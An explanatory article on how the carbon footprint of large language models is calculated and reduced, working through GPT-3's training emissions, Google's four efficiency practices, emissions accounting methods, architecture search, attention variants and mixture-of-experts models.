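# How technology companies cut the carbon footprint of large language models: choices of model, hardware and systems

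## How the carbon footprint of a language model is calculated

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It runs in data centres on specialised processors, often thousands of them, and most of its carbon footprint comes from the power stations that supply their electricity. Manufacturing the processors and constructing the data centres add to it. The footprint is usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

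Public concern about these emissions dates from 2019, when Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts published an alarming estimate for one Google research project. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt et al., 2019) introduced an online calculator that gave researchers an approximate figure based on the type of processor, the training time and the server's location. Researchers at Google thought that many of the estimates in circulation were far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) calculated the energy use and emissions of five large models, four of them Google's own. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2022) grouped Google's methods for cutting emissions into four practices: the choice of model, processor,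 data centre and location. Both papers dealt mainly with training. By 2025 people were sending chatbots billions of requests, and attention had moved to the environmental impact of answering them. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) measured this impact for Google's Gemini assistant.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual rule of thumb, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, is that 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. How the model processes tokens depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, processors work through a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference, or serving, means using the finished model to answer requests. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 and which is now the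 standard example in this field, has 175 billion parameters. Training it was a single job, but serving continues for as long as people use the model.

### The formula, worked for GPT-3

The calculation itself is short. Patterson and colleagues wrote it in 2021 as two multiplications, which in slightly tidied form are:

> Energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average power per processor (watts) × PUE ÷ 1,000
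>
> Emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

The power term covers the chip and its share of the memory, the fans, the network links and the ordinary processor that directs the work. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Cooling and power conversion account for the difference, so a PUE of 1.5 means half a unit of overhead energy for every unit used for computing. The industry average in 2020 was 1.58, against about 1.10 for the large cloud companies, according to Patterson and colleagues in 2022. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per unit of electricity, which depends on the power stations that feed the grid. Within North America, Lacoste and colleagues found values from 20 grams per kWh in Quebec to 737 in Iowa.

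OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre on V100s, graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The inputs for calculating its carbon footprint are 10,000 V100s at 330 watts each, 14.8 days of training, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.10 and a carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kWh.

1. 14.8 days is about 355 hours, so 10,000 processors work for 3.55 million processor-hours.
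2. At 330 watts each, they use about 1,170 MWh.
3. The PUE of 1.10 adds a tenth for overhead and brings the total to about 1,290 MWh.
4. At 0.429 tonnes per MWh, that energy carries about 553 tonnes of CO2e.

Patterson and colleagues, who did not round the training time, calculated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They estimate that a passenger jet emits 180 tonnes in total on a return trip between San Francisco and New York, so training GPT-3 emitted about as much as three such trips.

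The two parts of the result are not equally reliable. The energy figure of 1,287 MWh is fairly reliable, because OpenAI had published the total amount of computation and measured the power, the PUE and the speed of the processors for the 2021 paper. The figure of 10,000 GPUs is a guess from an NVIDIA press release, and the 14.8 days follow from that guess. But a wrong guess would have little effect on the energy figure, because a tenth as many processors would have needed ten times as long and used the same energy.

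The 552-tonne estimate is weaker because it uses the 2020 average carbon intensity for the whole United States, 0.429 kg per kWh, in place of the unpublished figure for one Microsoft data centre. With the regional figures that Lacoste and colleagues collected, the same energy use gives GPT-3 a footprint of about 26 tonnes in Quebec and about 950 in Iowa. A national average can also understate the carbon intensity of the electricity that data centres use. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) studied 403 very large American data centres between May 2024 and April 2025 and found that their electricity had a carbon intensity 52% above the national average, which was then 369 grams per kWh.

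The formula also covers only the run that produced the finished model. Developers usually make many smaller or failed attempts first, and in 2021 Patterson and colleagues conceded that outsiders cannot verify the emissions from those attempts.

Training runs have grown considerably since GPT-3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, nearly nine times GPT-3's total. Meta estimated the model's training emissions at 8,930 tonnes, in documentation reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That estimate uses the GPU's peak power rating of 700 watts, while the GPT-3 calculation uses a measured average for the whole system, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

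### Where the four practices enter

The number of processors and the hours they run depend on each other, which makes it hard to see what a developer can change. The calculation can instead start from the floating-point operation (FLOP), the basic unit of a model's work, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ of them. Each V100 performed 24.6 trillion per second while drawing 330 watts, or about 13 joules per trillion operations. Multiplying the number of operations by the energy per operation, then by the PUE, again gives 1,287 MWh.

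In this form, each of Google's practices, which the company calls the 4Ms, has its own factor. The 2022 paper gives a range for each.

| Practice | Google's name | Factor it lowers | Value for GPT-3 | Stated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an efficient model architecture | Model | Number of operations | 3.14 × 10²³ | 5–10 times |
| Use processors built for machine learning | Machine | Energy per operation | 13 joules per trillion | 2–5 times |
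| Use an efficient data centre | Mechanization | PUE | 1.10 | 1.4–2 times |
| Train where electricity is clean | Map | Carbon intensity | 0.429 kg per kWh | 5–10 times |

Because the factors are multiplied together, their savings multiply too, which is how Google arrives at its much larger claims for combined savings. Improvements in model, machine and mechanization all reduce electricity use and therefore the electricity bill. Choosing a location with cleaner electricity reduces the emissions from each unit of electricity but not the amount used.

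The ranges are round numbers, and Google has not been entirely consistent about them. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), the company's blog post on the same work, gives a saving from the model that starts at 3 times instead of 5. For data centres, lowering PUE from the average of 1.58 to 1.10 saves only a factor of 1.4. The upper figure of 2 also includes the effect of cloud companies keeping their servers busier, as the 2021 paper explains, but that effect appears elsewhere in the formula as fewer processor-hours for the same work. The effects of model and machine are not entirely separate either. Fetching data from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it, so a model that fetches a lot of data uses more energy per operation on any chip.

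A bigger reservation is that few developers of large models start from the baseline Google uses to measure these savings. The 2022 paper calls this baseline "orthodox choices": a conventional model on a general-purpose processor, in an ordinary company's own data centre, on an average grid. GPT-3 already ran on V100s, which the paper lists among the processors suited to machine learning, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. OpenAI could still have gained from a better architecture, a newer chip or a cleaner grid, but almost nothing from a more efficient data centre.

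### Which emissions count

The emissions discussed so far are operational emissions, which come from generating the electricity that runs and cools the computers. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and from constructing the data centres. Google's papers of 2021 and 2022 leave out embodied emissions, and the 2022 paper describes a full lifecycle estimate as "a larger, future study".

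Company reports divide emissions differently, into three "scopes" defined by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions accounting. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, for instance from diesel in its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the supply chain, including the factories that make its chips. Elsworth and colleagues treat Scopes 1 and 2 as operational emissions and Scope 3 as embodied emissions. Almost all of AI's operational emissions are Scope 2.

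There are two ways to count Scope 2 emissions, and the GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies with clean-energy contracts to report both (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026). Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company operates. Market-based accounting is based on the energy the company has bought, including credit for clean-energy contracts and certificates.

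Suppose a Google data centre uses 1,000 MWh of electricity at the company's average emissions per MWh for 2024, which Elsworth and colleagues report. Its emissions are 345 tonnes by the location-based method. The market-based method subtracts 251 tonnes for Google's clean-energy purchases, leaving 94 tonnes for the same computing work and the same electricity.

A company that buys enough clean energy can report market-based emissions of zero. Training Meta's Llama 4 models produced 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions and 0 tonnes of market-based emissions, according to Meta's documentation in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, because the company matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. The clean energy can come from a different place and time than the electricity use it is matched with. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues pointed out that the current rules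 let a company match a megawatt-hour of clean energy from Montana in November with one it used in Georgia in July. Those rules are disputed and under revision, with a new standard due in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

Anyone comparing two published footprints has to check first whether they use the same method. The 552-tonne figure for GPT-3 is based on the grid's average emissions and gives no credit for clean-energy purchases, while the emissions that Elsworth and colleagues report for a Gemini prompt are market-based, meaning they take such purchases into account.

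### Training and serving together

A model that people actually use goes on consuming electricity after its training ends. The 2021 paper therefore gives a formula for both phases:

> Emissions = (training energy + number of requests × energy per request) × carbon intensity

A model that takes more energy to train can still use less energy overall if it takes less to serve, so a developer who compares only training energy may reject the better model. Patterson and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that uses 10% of its energy for training and 90% for serving. If a new version doubles the training energy but cuts the serving energy by 20%, training rises from 10 units to 20, serving falls from 90 to 72, and the total falls from 100 to 92.

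The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that serving takes 90% of the original energy. If the new version still doubles training energy and cuts serving energy by 20%, it breaks even when serving's share is five-sixths, or about 83%, and raises total energy when the share is lower. The 2021 paper took its split from NVIDIA, which had estimated that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon's cloud business, which had put it at 90%. Patterson and colleagues reported a lower share at Google in 2022. In one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, inference used about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy and training used two-fifths. At that ratio, the model in the example would raise total energy by 28%. Google's figure includes research and experiments that never became products, so inference could easily account for closer to 90%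 of the energy used by a single popular chatbot.

To calculate the footprint of serving, Elsworth and colleagues start with the energy used by all the machines assigned to the Gemini assistant, including idle machines held in reserve, rather than the hours and processors of one job. They divide that energy by the number of prompts, multiply by carbon intensity as before, and add a share of Scope 1 emissions and of the emissions from making the hardware. Their figure excludes the energy used to train Gemini, so it covers a different stage from the GPT-3 figure, which includes only training.

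## Cheaper Transformer designs and the cost of searching for them

The number of operations in a training run is the number of training steps multiplied by the operations per step. A better-designed model can reach the same quality with fewer parameters, which reduces the operations per step, or learn more from each step, which reduces the number of steps. Both improvements are possible in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

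Nearly all large language models are versions of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It is a stack of similar layers, each with two main parts. Self-attention updates each token with information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Researchers have proposed many changes to both parts, some worked out by hand and others found with neural architecture search, in which a computer generates and tests thousands of designs.

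### How a neural architecture search works

A typical search goes like this:

1. The researchers define a search space, meaning the set of designs that the program may try.
2. They choose a proxy task, a small and cheap version of the real job, such as training a small model for a few hours.
3. The program makes random changes to existing designs, trains each new candidate on the proxy task and favours the best ones as parents for further changes.
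4. The researchers enlarge the winning design and train it in full.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search of this kind at Google, which used English-to-German translation as the task. The program started from the standard Transformer and tried about 15,000 designs. To save computation, the researchers checked candidates early in training and stopped training those that did badly. Over 13,000 failed the first check, which kept the search to 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion. The researchers then trained the best 20 designs for longer to choose among them.

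*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), from another Google team, describes a freer search. Its search program could rewrite the model's code at the level of single operations such as adding, multiplying or taking a maximum, whereas the 2019 program could only rearrange ready-made blocks such as self-attention. Most random programs built from single operations are useless. Of those as long as the Transformer's own, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so this search also had to start from copies of the Transformer.

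The team wanted the design that reached the best quality in 24 hours on one TPU v2, an early version of Google's machine-learning processor. They tested each candidate for at most seven hours, because a standard Transformer reaches most of its 24-hour quality in that time. At each of four hurdles, they dropped the worse half. The average test took about 1.1 hours, so 25,000 candidates took about 27,500 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of what 24-hour tests would have needed.

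A search that uses a proxy task may favor changes that help small models more than large ones. One change in the winning design, a much wider feed-forward block, greatly improved results at 35 million parameters but helped larger models less, and the researchers left it out.

### What the two searches found

*Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes the Evolved Transformer as adding convolution, which combines each token with its near neighbours, on a path alongside self-attention. With 131 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer matches the translation quality of a standard Transformer with 210 million.

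Training the Evolved Transformer takes 1.6 times fewer operations than training the standard model, but the energy saving is smaller. On TPU v2 chips, Patterson and colleagues measured 30 kWh for the Evolved Transformer and 40 kWh for the standard model, a factor of about 1.3. On P100s, NVIDIA graphics processors from 2016, the figures were 185 and 221 kWh, a factor of 1.2. The energy saving was smaller because both kinds of chip performed fewer operations per second on the new design.

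Even the factor of 1.3 did not hold everywhere. When the Primer team trained small language models on web text, the Evolved Transformer was only 0.89 to 0.98 times as fast as the standard design. The 2019 search had compared designs after equal numbers of training steps and ignored how long each step took. The Evolved Transformer has more layers, so each of its steps takes longer.

The Primer search measured training time directly, and most of the gains in the model it found come from two simple changes. The first is in the feed-forward block, where a standard Transformer applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer squares the result. The second change adds a small convolution inside self-attention. For each token, self-attention computes three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values, which determine what the token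 takes from the others. Primer blends each set with those of the two preceding tokens. The changes make each training step about 10% slower in the largest comparison with T5, a Google language model from 2019, but the model needs far fewer steps.

That comparison produced Primer's main figure of 4.2 times less computation. The team trained versions with about 540 million parameters and also included a T5 strengthened with a few improvements that other researchers had already found.

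| Design | TPU v3 hours to match the original T5 | TPU v3 hours to match the strengthened T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 15,700 | – |
| Strengthened T5 | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

The known improvements alone cut training time by a factor of 3.4. Primer cuts it by a further factor of 1.2 at that level of quality, and by a further factor of 2 at the higher quality that the strengthened T5 eventually reaches. Google's case study of a 747-fold cut in emissions uses the full factor of 4.2 because its baseline is the original Transformer.

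The measured saving also depends on how long the models train. A model of fixed size improves more and more slowly, so the saving looks bigger the longer the baseline trains. David So and colleagues acknowledge this, and copied T5's published training setup to avoid picking a flattering length. In shorter runs with 110 million parameters, Primer was 1.7 to 1.9 times as efficient as the standard design. With 1.9 billion parameters, in a setup resembling a small GPT-3, it needed a third of the computation and did as well or better on 26 of 27 test tasks.

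Little of this saving carries over to serving. Needing fewer training steps does not reduce the energy a finished model uses, and a Primer that is slower per step in training is probably slower per token in use as well. Primer saves energy in serving only if a smaller Primer can replace a larger Transformer. The team found better quality for a given running time at most quality levels, but only in small models.

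### How many training runs repay a search

The search for the Evolved Transformer used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO2e. Google then used the design for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, whose training took 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the new design avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search emitted.

The 2021 paper does not explain how Google calculated the saving of 48.5 tonnes. The figure implies that a standard Transformer would have needed 1.5 times as much energy, which is more than the factor of 1.3 in the translation test. With a factor of 1.3, the saving would be about 29 tonnes, still nine times the emissions from the search. With the speeds that the Primer team later measured on web text, there would be no saving. Those tests used much smaller models, so they do not settle how much Meena saved, but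 the estimate that the saving was 15 times the search's emissions is much less certain than the 3.2 tonnes for the search itself.

If a training run with the new design uses energy *E* and the old design would have used *r* times as much, each run saves *E* × (*r* − 1). At *r* = 1.3, a single run offsets the 7.5 MWh search if it uses at least 25 MWh, about a fiftieth of the energy used to train GPT-3. The small translation model saves only 10 kWh per run on TPU v2 chips, so offsetting the search would take 750 runs. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a search is worthwhile if developers train the resulting model "more than a few times", but the number of runs needed depends on how much energy each one saves.

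Primer's search used 6.2 MWh. The power and training time that So and colleagues report imply that one training run of the 1.9-billion-parameter Transformer used about 27 MWh. Cutting the computation to a third would save about 18 MWh, nearly three times the energy of the search. The saving is nine times as large as the search when both are measured in operations, because the large models ran on newer chips that use less energy per operation.

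That one run would have saved less carbon than the search emitted. The paper gives a saving of 9.75 tonnes, but its arithmetic is off by a factor of ten. Its formula yields 0.98 tonnes, compared with 2.06 tonnes emitted by the search. The search ran in Georgia, while the large models trained in Oklahoma, where Google's electricity had about a sixth of the carbon intensity.

Later methods made searching even cheaper. According to *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022), some restrict the search space to the features that matter most. Others avoid training every candidate from scratch by training one large network that contains all the options and then picking the best combination. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) used this approach and put the cost of one search at $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved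 Transformer. The $150,000 figure looks far too high. The Evolved Transformer search, done in 2019, took about 32,600 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $11,000 at the cloud price Patterson and colleagues quote.

### How an estimate came out 88 times too high

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that this same search would have emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e, a figure that caused alarm that year. They had no access to Google's records, so they took the 979 million training steps from the published paper on the search and assumed that it ran on P100s in an average American data centre. They also assumed that every step trained a full-size Transformer on eight processors, which takes about one second, for a total of 2.2 million processor-hours.

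The search in fact used a proxy task. Its candidates were versions of the smaller "base" Transformer, and each step processed 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, few enough to fit on a single chip. With these two corrections, the same estimation method gives about 117,000 processor-hours and 15.2 tonnes, 18.7 times less. Patterson and colleagues then replaced the US average conditions with those of the actual search, which ran on 200 TPU v2 chips in Georgia for 6.8 days, and got 3.2 tonnes.

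| | Strubell and colleagues' assumption | Actual search | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Full-size Transformer | Base Transformer | 2.3 times |
| Tokens per step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times |
| Processor | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 times |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times |
| Carbon intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.423 | 0.431 | None (2% too low) |

The last three rows combine to a factor of about 4.7, which Google usually gives as "about 5". Multiplying 18.7 by 4.7 gives 88.

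Only the factor of 18.7 is an error in the ordinary sense. Strubell and colleagues set out to estimate what the search would emit under average conditions, and the corrected answer to that question is 15.2 tonnes. This may be too low, because they estimated that a P100 and its share of the server draw 189 watts, while Google later measured an average of 271. Using Google's measurement would raise the figure to about 22 tonnes. The remaining difference from 3.2 tonnes comes from Google's better chips and data centre.

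Outsiders would have struggled to estimate the search's emissions correctly. The 2019 paper described the proxy task, but Patterson and colleagues, who include all three of its authors, agree that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections. The paper gave no figures for energy or emissions, and nobody outside Google could have looked up the chips' power draw during the search or the carbon intensity of the electricity that month. The correction led Google's researchers to recommend that authors publish energy and emissions with their results. Strubell made suggestions for the 2021 paper.

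Press accounts and several research papers later made a bigger mistake by treating the 284 tonnes estimated for the search, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, as the emissions from training one model. A search happens once for a given type of problem and search space, and anyone can then reuse the design. Patterson and colleagues compare it to running supercomputer simulations to design a better light bulb, where nobody would add the supercomputer's emissions to every bulb sold.

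Training the Evolved Transformer itself took 120 chip-hours and cost about $40, according to Patterson and colleagues in 2022. They estimated its emissions at 2.4 kg, 120,000 times less than the widely cited figure. The 2.4 kg estimate includes credit for Google's clean-energy purchases in Iowa. Without that credit, training emitted about 14 kg, still roughly 20,000 times less than the widely cited figure. By 2022, more than 1,250 papers had cited the 2019 study as a source for AI's emissions. One later extrapolation predicted that training a single future model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

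### Most improvements do not carry over

A new design saves energy widely only if it works in other people's models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer under the same conditions, in models of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no improvement. One explanation they consider is that a change often depends on details of the code or task it was developed for.

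Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported much the same result for 19 newer changes tested at the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens, using almost exactly the same amount of computation, and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. They demanded stronger evidence than usual because, among 19 changes, a few would probably look good by luck. Two changes passed, but one of them failed to train with 3 billion parameters.

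Primer's squared ReLU was among the 19. It raised the average score by half a percentage point, from 48.3% to 48.8%, which was not enough to rule out chance. With 3 billion parameters the gain was 0.9 points, but this came from a single run. The experiment did not fully test Primer's claim, which is that it needs less computation to reach the same quality. The researchers compared quality at equal computation instead, and they did not adjust the training settings for each change or try Primer's convolution. A small gain in score can correspond to a sizeable saving in training time, because quality rises slowly late in training.

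The improvements that developers widely adopted are mostly the simpler ones. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard design shared by Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, and the Qwen and Mistral models. It includes a simpler way of normalising numbers between layers and a feed-forward block in which one set of numbers scales another. These are essentially the changes in the strengthened T5 that Primer beat by a factor of 1.2 to 2. A developer who starts from today's standard design already has most of the 4.2-fold saving.

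### Cheaper attention

Grouped-query attention, another part of the standard design, saves energy mainly in serving. When a model writes text, it stores the keys and values of every token so far and reads them all again to produce each new token. The longer the text, the more energy this reading takes. Self-attention normally runs in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set, so the model has less to store and read.

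The baseline model in Zhao and colleagues' tests has 32 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so it stores a quarter of what it would if each head had its own set. At two bytes per number, a model of that shape would need about 5 gigabytes instead of 20 to store the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens. The smaller store takes less energy to read and leaves room for the processor to serve more users at once.

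The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with latent attention, which stores one compressed set of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93% less storage for keys and values than its previous 67-billion-parameter model and could generate text up to 5.8 times as fast. Latent attention accounts for only part of the speedup, because V2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

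Linear attention and state-space layers replace the growing store with a summary of fixed size. They update it with each token, so the work per token stays the same however long the text becomes. A fixed summary loses detail, so developers tend to build hybrids that keep some layers of full attention. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has three linear layers for every full one. The company reported a store up to 75% smaller and text generation up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. The gain is much smaller for a short question to a chatbot, because the store is already small and most of the memory traffic comes from reading the model's parameters.

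## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model that uses the same number of operations. More parameters generally improve results, so a developer can get a better model for the same computation, or the same quality with less computation.

### How the router works

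The experts replace the feed-forward block in some or all of a Transformer's layers, while self-attention stays as it was. Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own parameters, and a small component called the router selects the experts for each token. DeepSeek (2024) describes the process for its V3 model, which has 256 selectable experts in each such layer:

1. The router compares the list of numbers that represents the token with a similar list for each expert, and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
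2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight each calculate an output, as does a shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

If *u* is the token's list of numbers and *sᵢ* is the score of expert *i*, the result is:

> output = *u* + shared expert(*u*) + Σ *gᵢ* × expertᵢ(*u*), where *gᵢ* = *sᵢ* ÷ (sum of the eight selected scores)

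The next token may go to eight different experts. The router learns its scoring during training, along with the rest of the model.

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two models trained at Google that show how using experts affects computation and memory. One is dense and has 8.7 billion parameters. In the other, every second layer has 64 experts, of which each token uses two. This second model has 143 billion parameters, but only 9.8 billion are active for any one token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and inactive parameters require none, so the second model performs only 13% more operations per token. It needs about 16 times as much memory, 286 gigabytes instead of 17 at two bytes per parameter, because all the experts must be kept in memory in case the next token uses them.

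### Load balancing and traffic between chips

An unconstrained router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, which makes the router even more likely to select them, and the others learn little. Uneven use also wastes energy, because the experts of a large model sit on different chips, and the chips with less-used experts wait for the busiest ones.

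The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use of the experts to the loss that training minimises. Du and colleagues used a small penalty. A large one lowers the model's quality, so DeepSeek relied mainly on another method, which adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, the number is lowered if the expert was overloaded and raised if it was underloaded. The number affects which experts are selected but not how their outputs are weighted.

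Spreading the experts over many chips also adds communication, because in every mixture-of-experts layer the data for each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek spread its experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines, where this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. Its engineers avoided nearly all of the delay by limiting each token to experts on four machines and having the GPUs compute on some tokens while the data for others is in transit. The communication still uses energy and occupies 20 of the 132 computing units in each GPU.

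### The first energy comparisons

In 2021 Patterson and colleagues published energy figures for two of Google's early mixture-of-experts models, GShard-600B and the Switch Transformer, alongside dense models.

| Model | Purpose | Total parameters | Active per token | Training operations | Training energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B | Translation | 619 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 24 |
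| Switch Transformer | General text tasks | 1,500 billion | 1.5 billion | 8.2 × 10²² | 179 |
| T5 (dense) | General text tasks | 11 billion | 11 billion | 4.1 × 10²² | 86 |
| GPT-3 (dense) | General text tasks | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1,287 |

GPT-3 used about 55 times as much energy as GShard, by the paper's rounded figure, but sparsity explains only part of the difference. GPT-3's V100s used 2.2 times as much energy per operation as GShard's TPU v3 chips. The remaining factor of about 24 comes from the number of operations, and much of it is due to the models' different purposes. GShard translates, while GPT-3 answers questions, summarises and writes, and the two have no common test of quality. Even a dense translation model would have taken far less training than GPT-3.

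The 2021 paper nevertheless states that large sparse models can use less than a tenth of the energy of large dense ones "without sacrificing accuracy". Of its two examples, only GShard meets that threshold. The Switch Transformer, which is closer to GPT-3 in purpose, used about a seventh of GPT-3's energy. More efficient chips account for a factor of about 1.9 in that difference, and fewer operations for the other factor of 3.8. In a fairer comparison, against dense T5 models on the same hardware, the Switch Transformer trained up to seven times as fast.

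### GLaM against GPT-3

GLaM, which Google finished in 2021, is a general language model like GPT-3. Du and colleagues tested it on 29 of the tasks used to test GPT-3. It has 1.2 trillion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-3. Every second layer has 64 experts, and the model uses two of them for each token, so only about 95 billion parameters (8%) are active per token.

| | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
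| Average score with no worked examples in the prompt | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| Average score with one example | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Average score with a few examples | 65.2 | 68.1 |
| Operations per token when in use | 350 billion | 180 billion |
| Training energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 456 |

GLaM did better in six of the seven task categories. Some of its largest advantages were on general-knowledge questions, where the extra parameters seem to help the model store facts.

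GLaM's 2.8-fold saving in training energy over GPT-3 came almost entirely from Google's newer TPU v4 chips and its software, rather than from sparsity. GLaM uses about half as many operations per token as GPT-3, but it trained on twice as many tokens (600 billion against 300 billion), so the two training runs took almost the same number of operations. Sparsity did contribute to GLaM's higher scores.

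Sparsity did save energy when the aim was only to match GPT-3. GLaM reached similar or slightly better scores after 280 billion tokens and 213 MWh, a sixth of GPT-3's energy. At that point it had used about half as many operations, so sparsity and other changes to the model and data account for a factor of about two, and chips and software for about three. (The 14-fold gap in emissions that Google reports for the full training run also reflects a cleaner grid.)

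Even the factor of two is uncertain, because the two companies used different training text, and Du and colleagues found that careful filtering of web pages noticeably improved a smaller version of GLaM. Their comparison with dense models trained on the same text avoids this problem. For a similar number of operations per token, the mixture-of-experts models scored higher and needed less text to reach a given score. On tests of language understanding, however, the advantage appeared only in the larger models.

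### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Two later models, DeepSeek-V3 and the dense Llama 3.1 405B, can be compared more directly because they were trained on similar chips and almost the same number of tokens. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links between chips, and Meta used H100s. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Llama, according to Meta's documentation, on about 15 trillion.

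Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, this rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the published figure.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
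| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion | 1.0 |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11 |

DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models, especially in mathematics and programming, so the company does not seem to have saved computation by accepting a worse model. By these figures, the difference in active parameters explains the entire gap in GPU-hours, since each GPU performed about 330 trillion operations per second in both runs. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, which can in theory double a GPU's speed, but communication and other overheads apparently cancelled out any gain.

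But a dense model would probably not need 405 billion parameters to match DeepSeek-V3. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, estimate that a dense model needs four to six times as many parameters as a mixture-of-experts model activates per token to reach the same quality. A dense model would therefore need roughly 150 to 220 billion parameters to match DeepSeek-V3. Sparsity would then explain a factor of four to six in the 11-fold difference, and better training text, DeepSeek's other design changes and Meta's choice of such a large model would explain the remaining factor of about two to three.

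This split is rough. The two researchers, who work at the chipmaker AMD, based their estimate mainly on models with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters. In the formula they used, small differences in a model's error imply large differences in size. DeepSeek's GPU-hours also leave out its earlier research and experiments.

### Why small batches save less

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to serve efficiently than to train efficiently. When a model writes text, its chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory, so servers process requests in batches that can share each reading. In a dense model, a batch of 16 requests shares one reading of every parameter, but in a mixture-of-experts model each request may need different experts, and the chip has to read every expert that any of them needs.

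Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, measured this effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Each token uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer. A batch of 16 tokens used 49 experts on average, fewer than the roughly 82 expected if each token's experts were picked at random. A batch of 64 used 77, or 60% of the total. As the batch grew from 16 to 64 tokens, the energy per token fell from 3.79 joules to 1.54.

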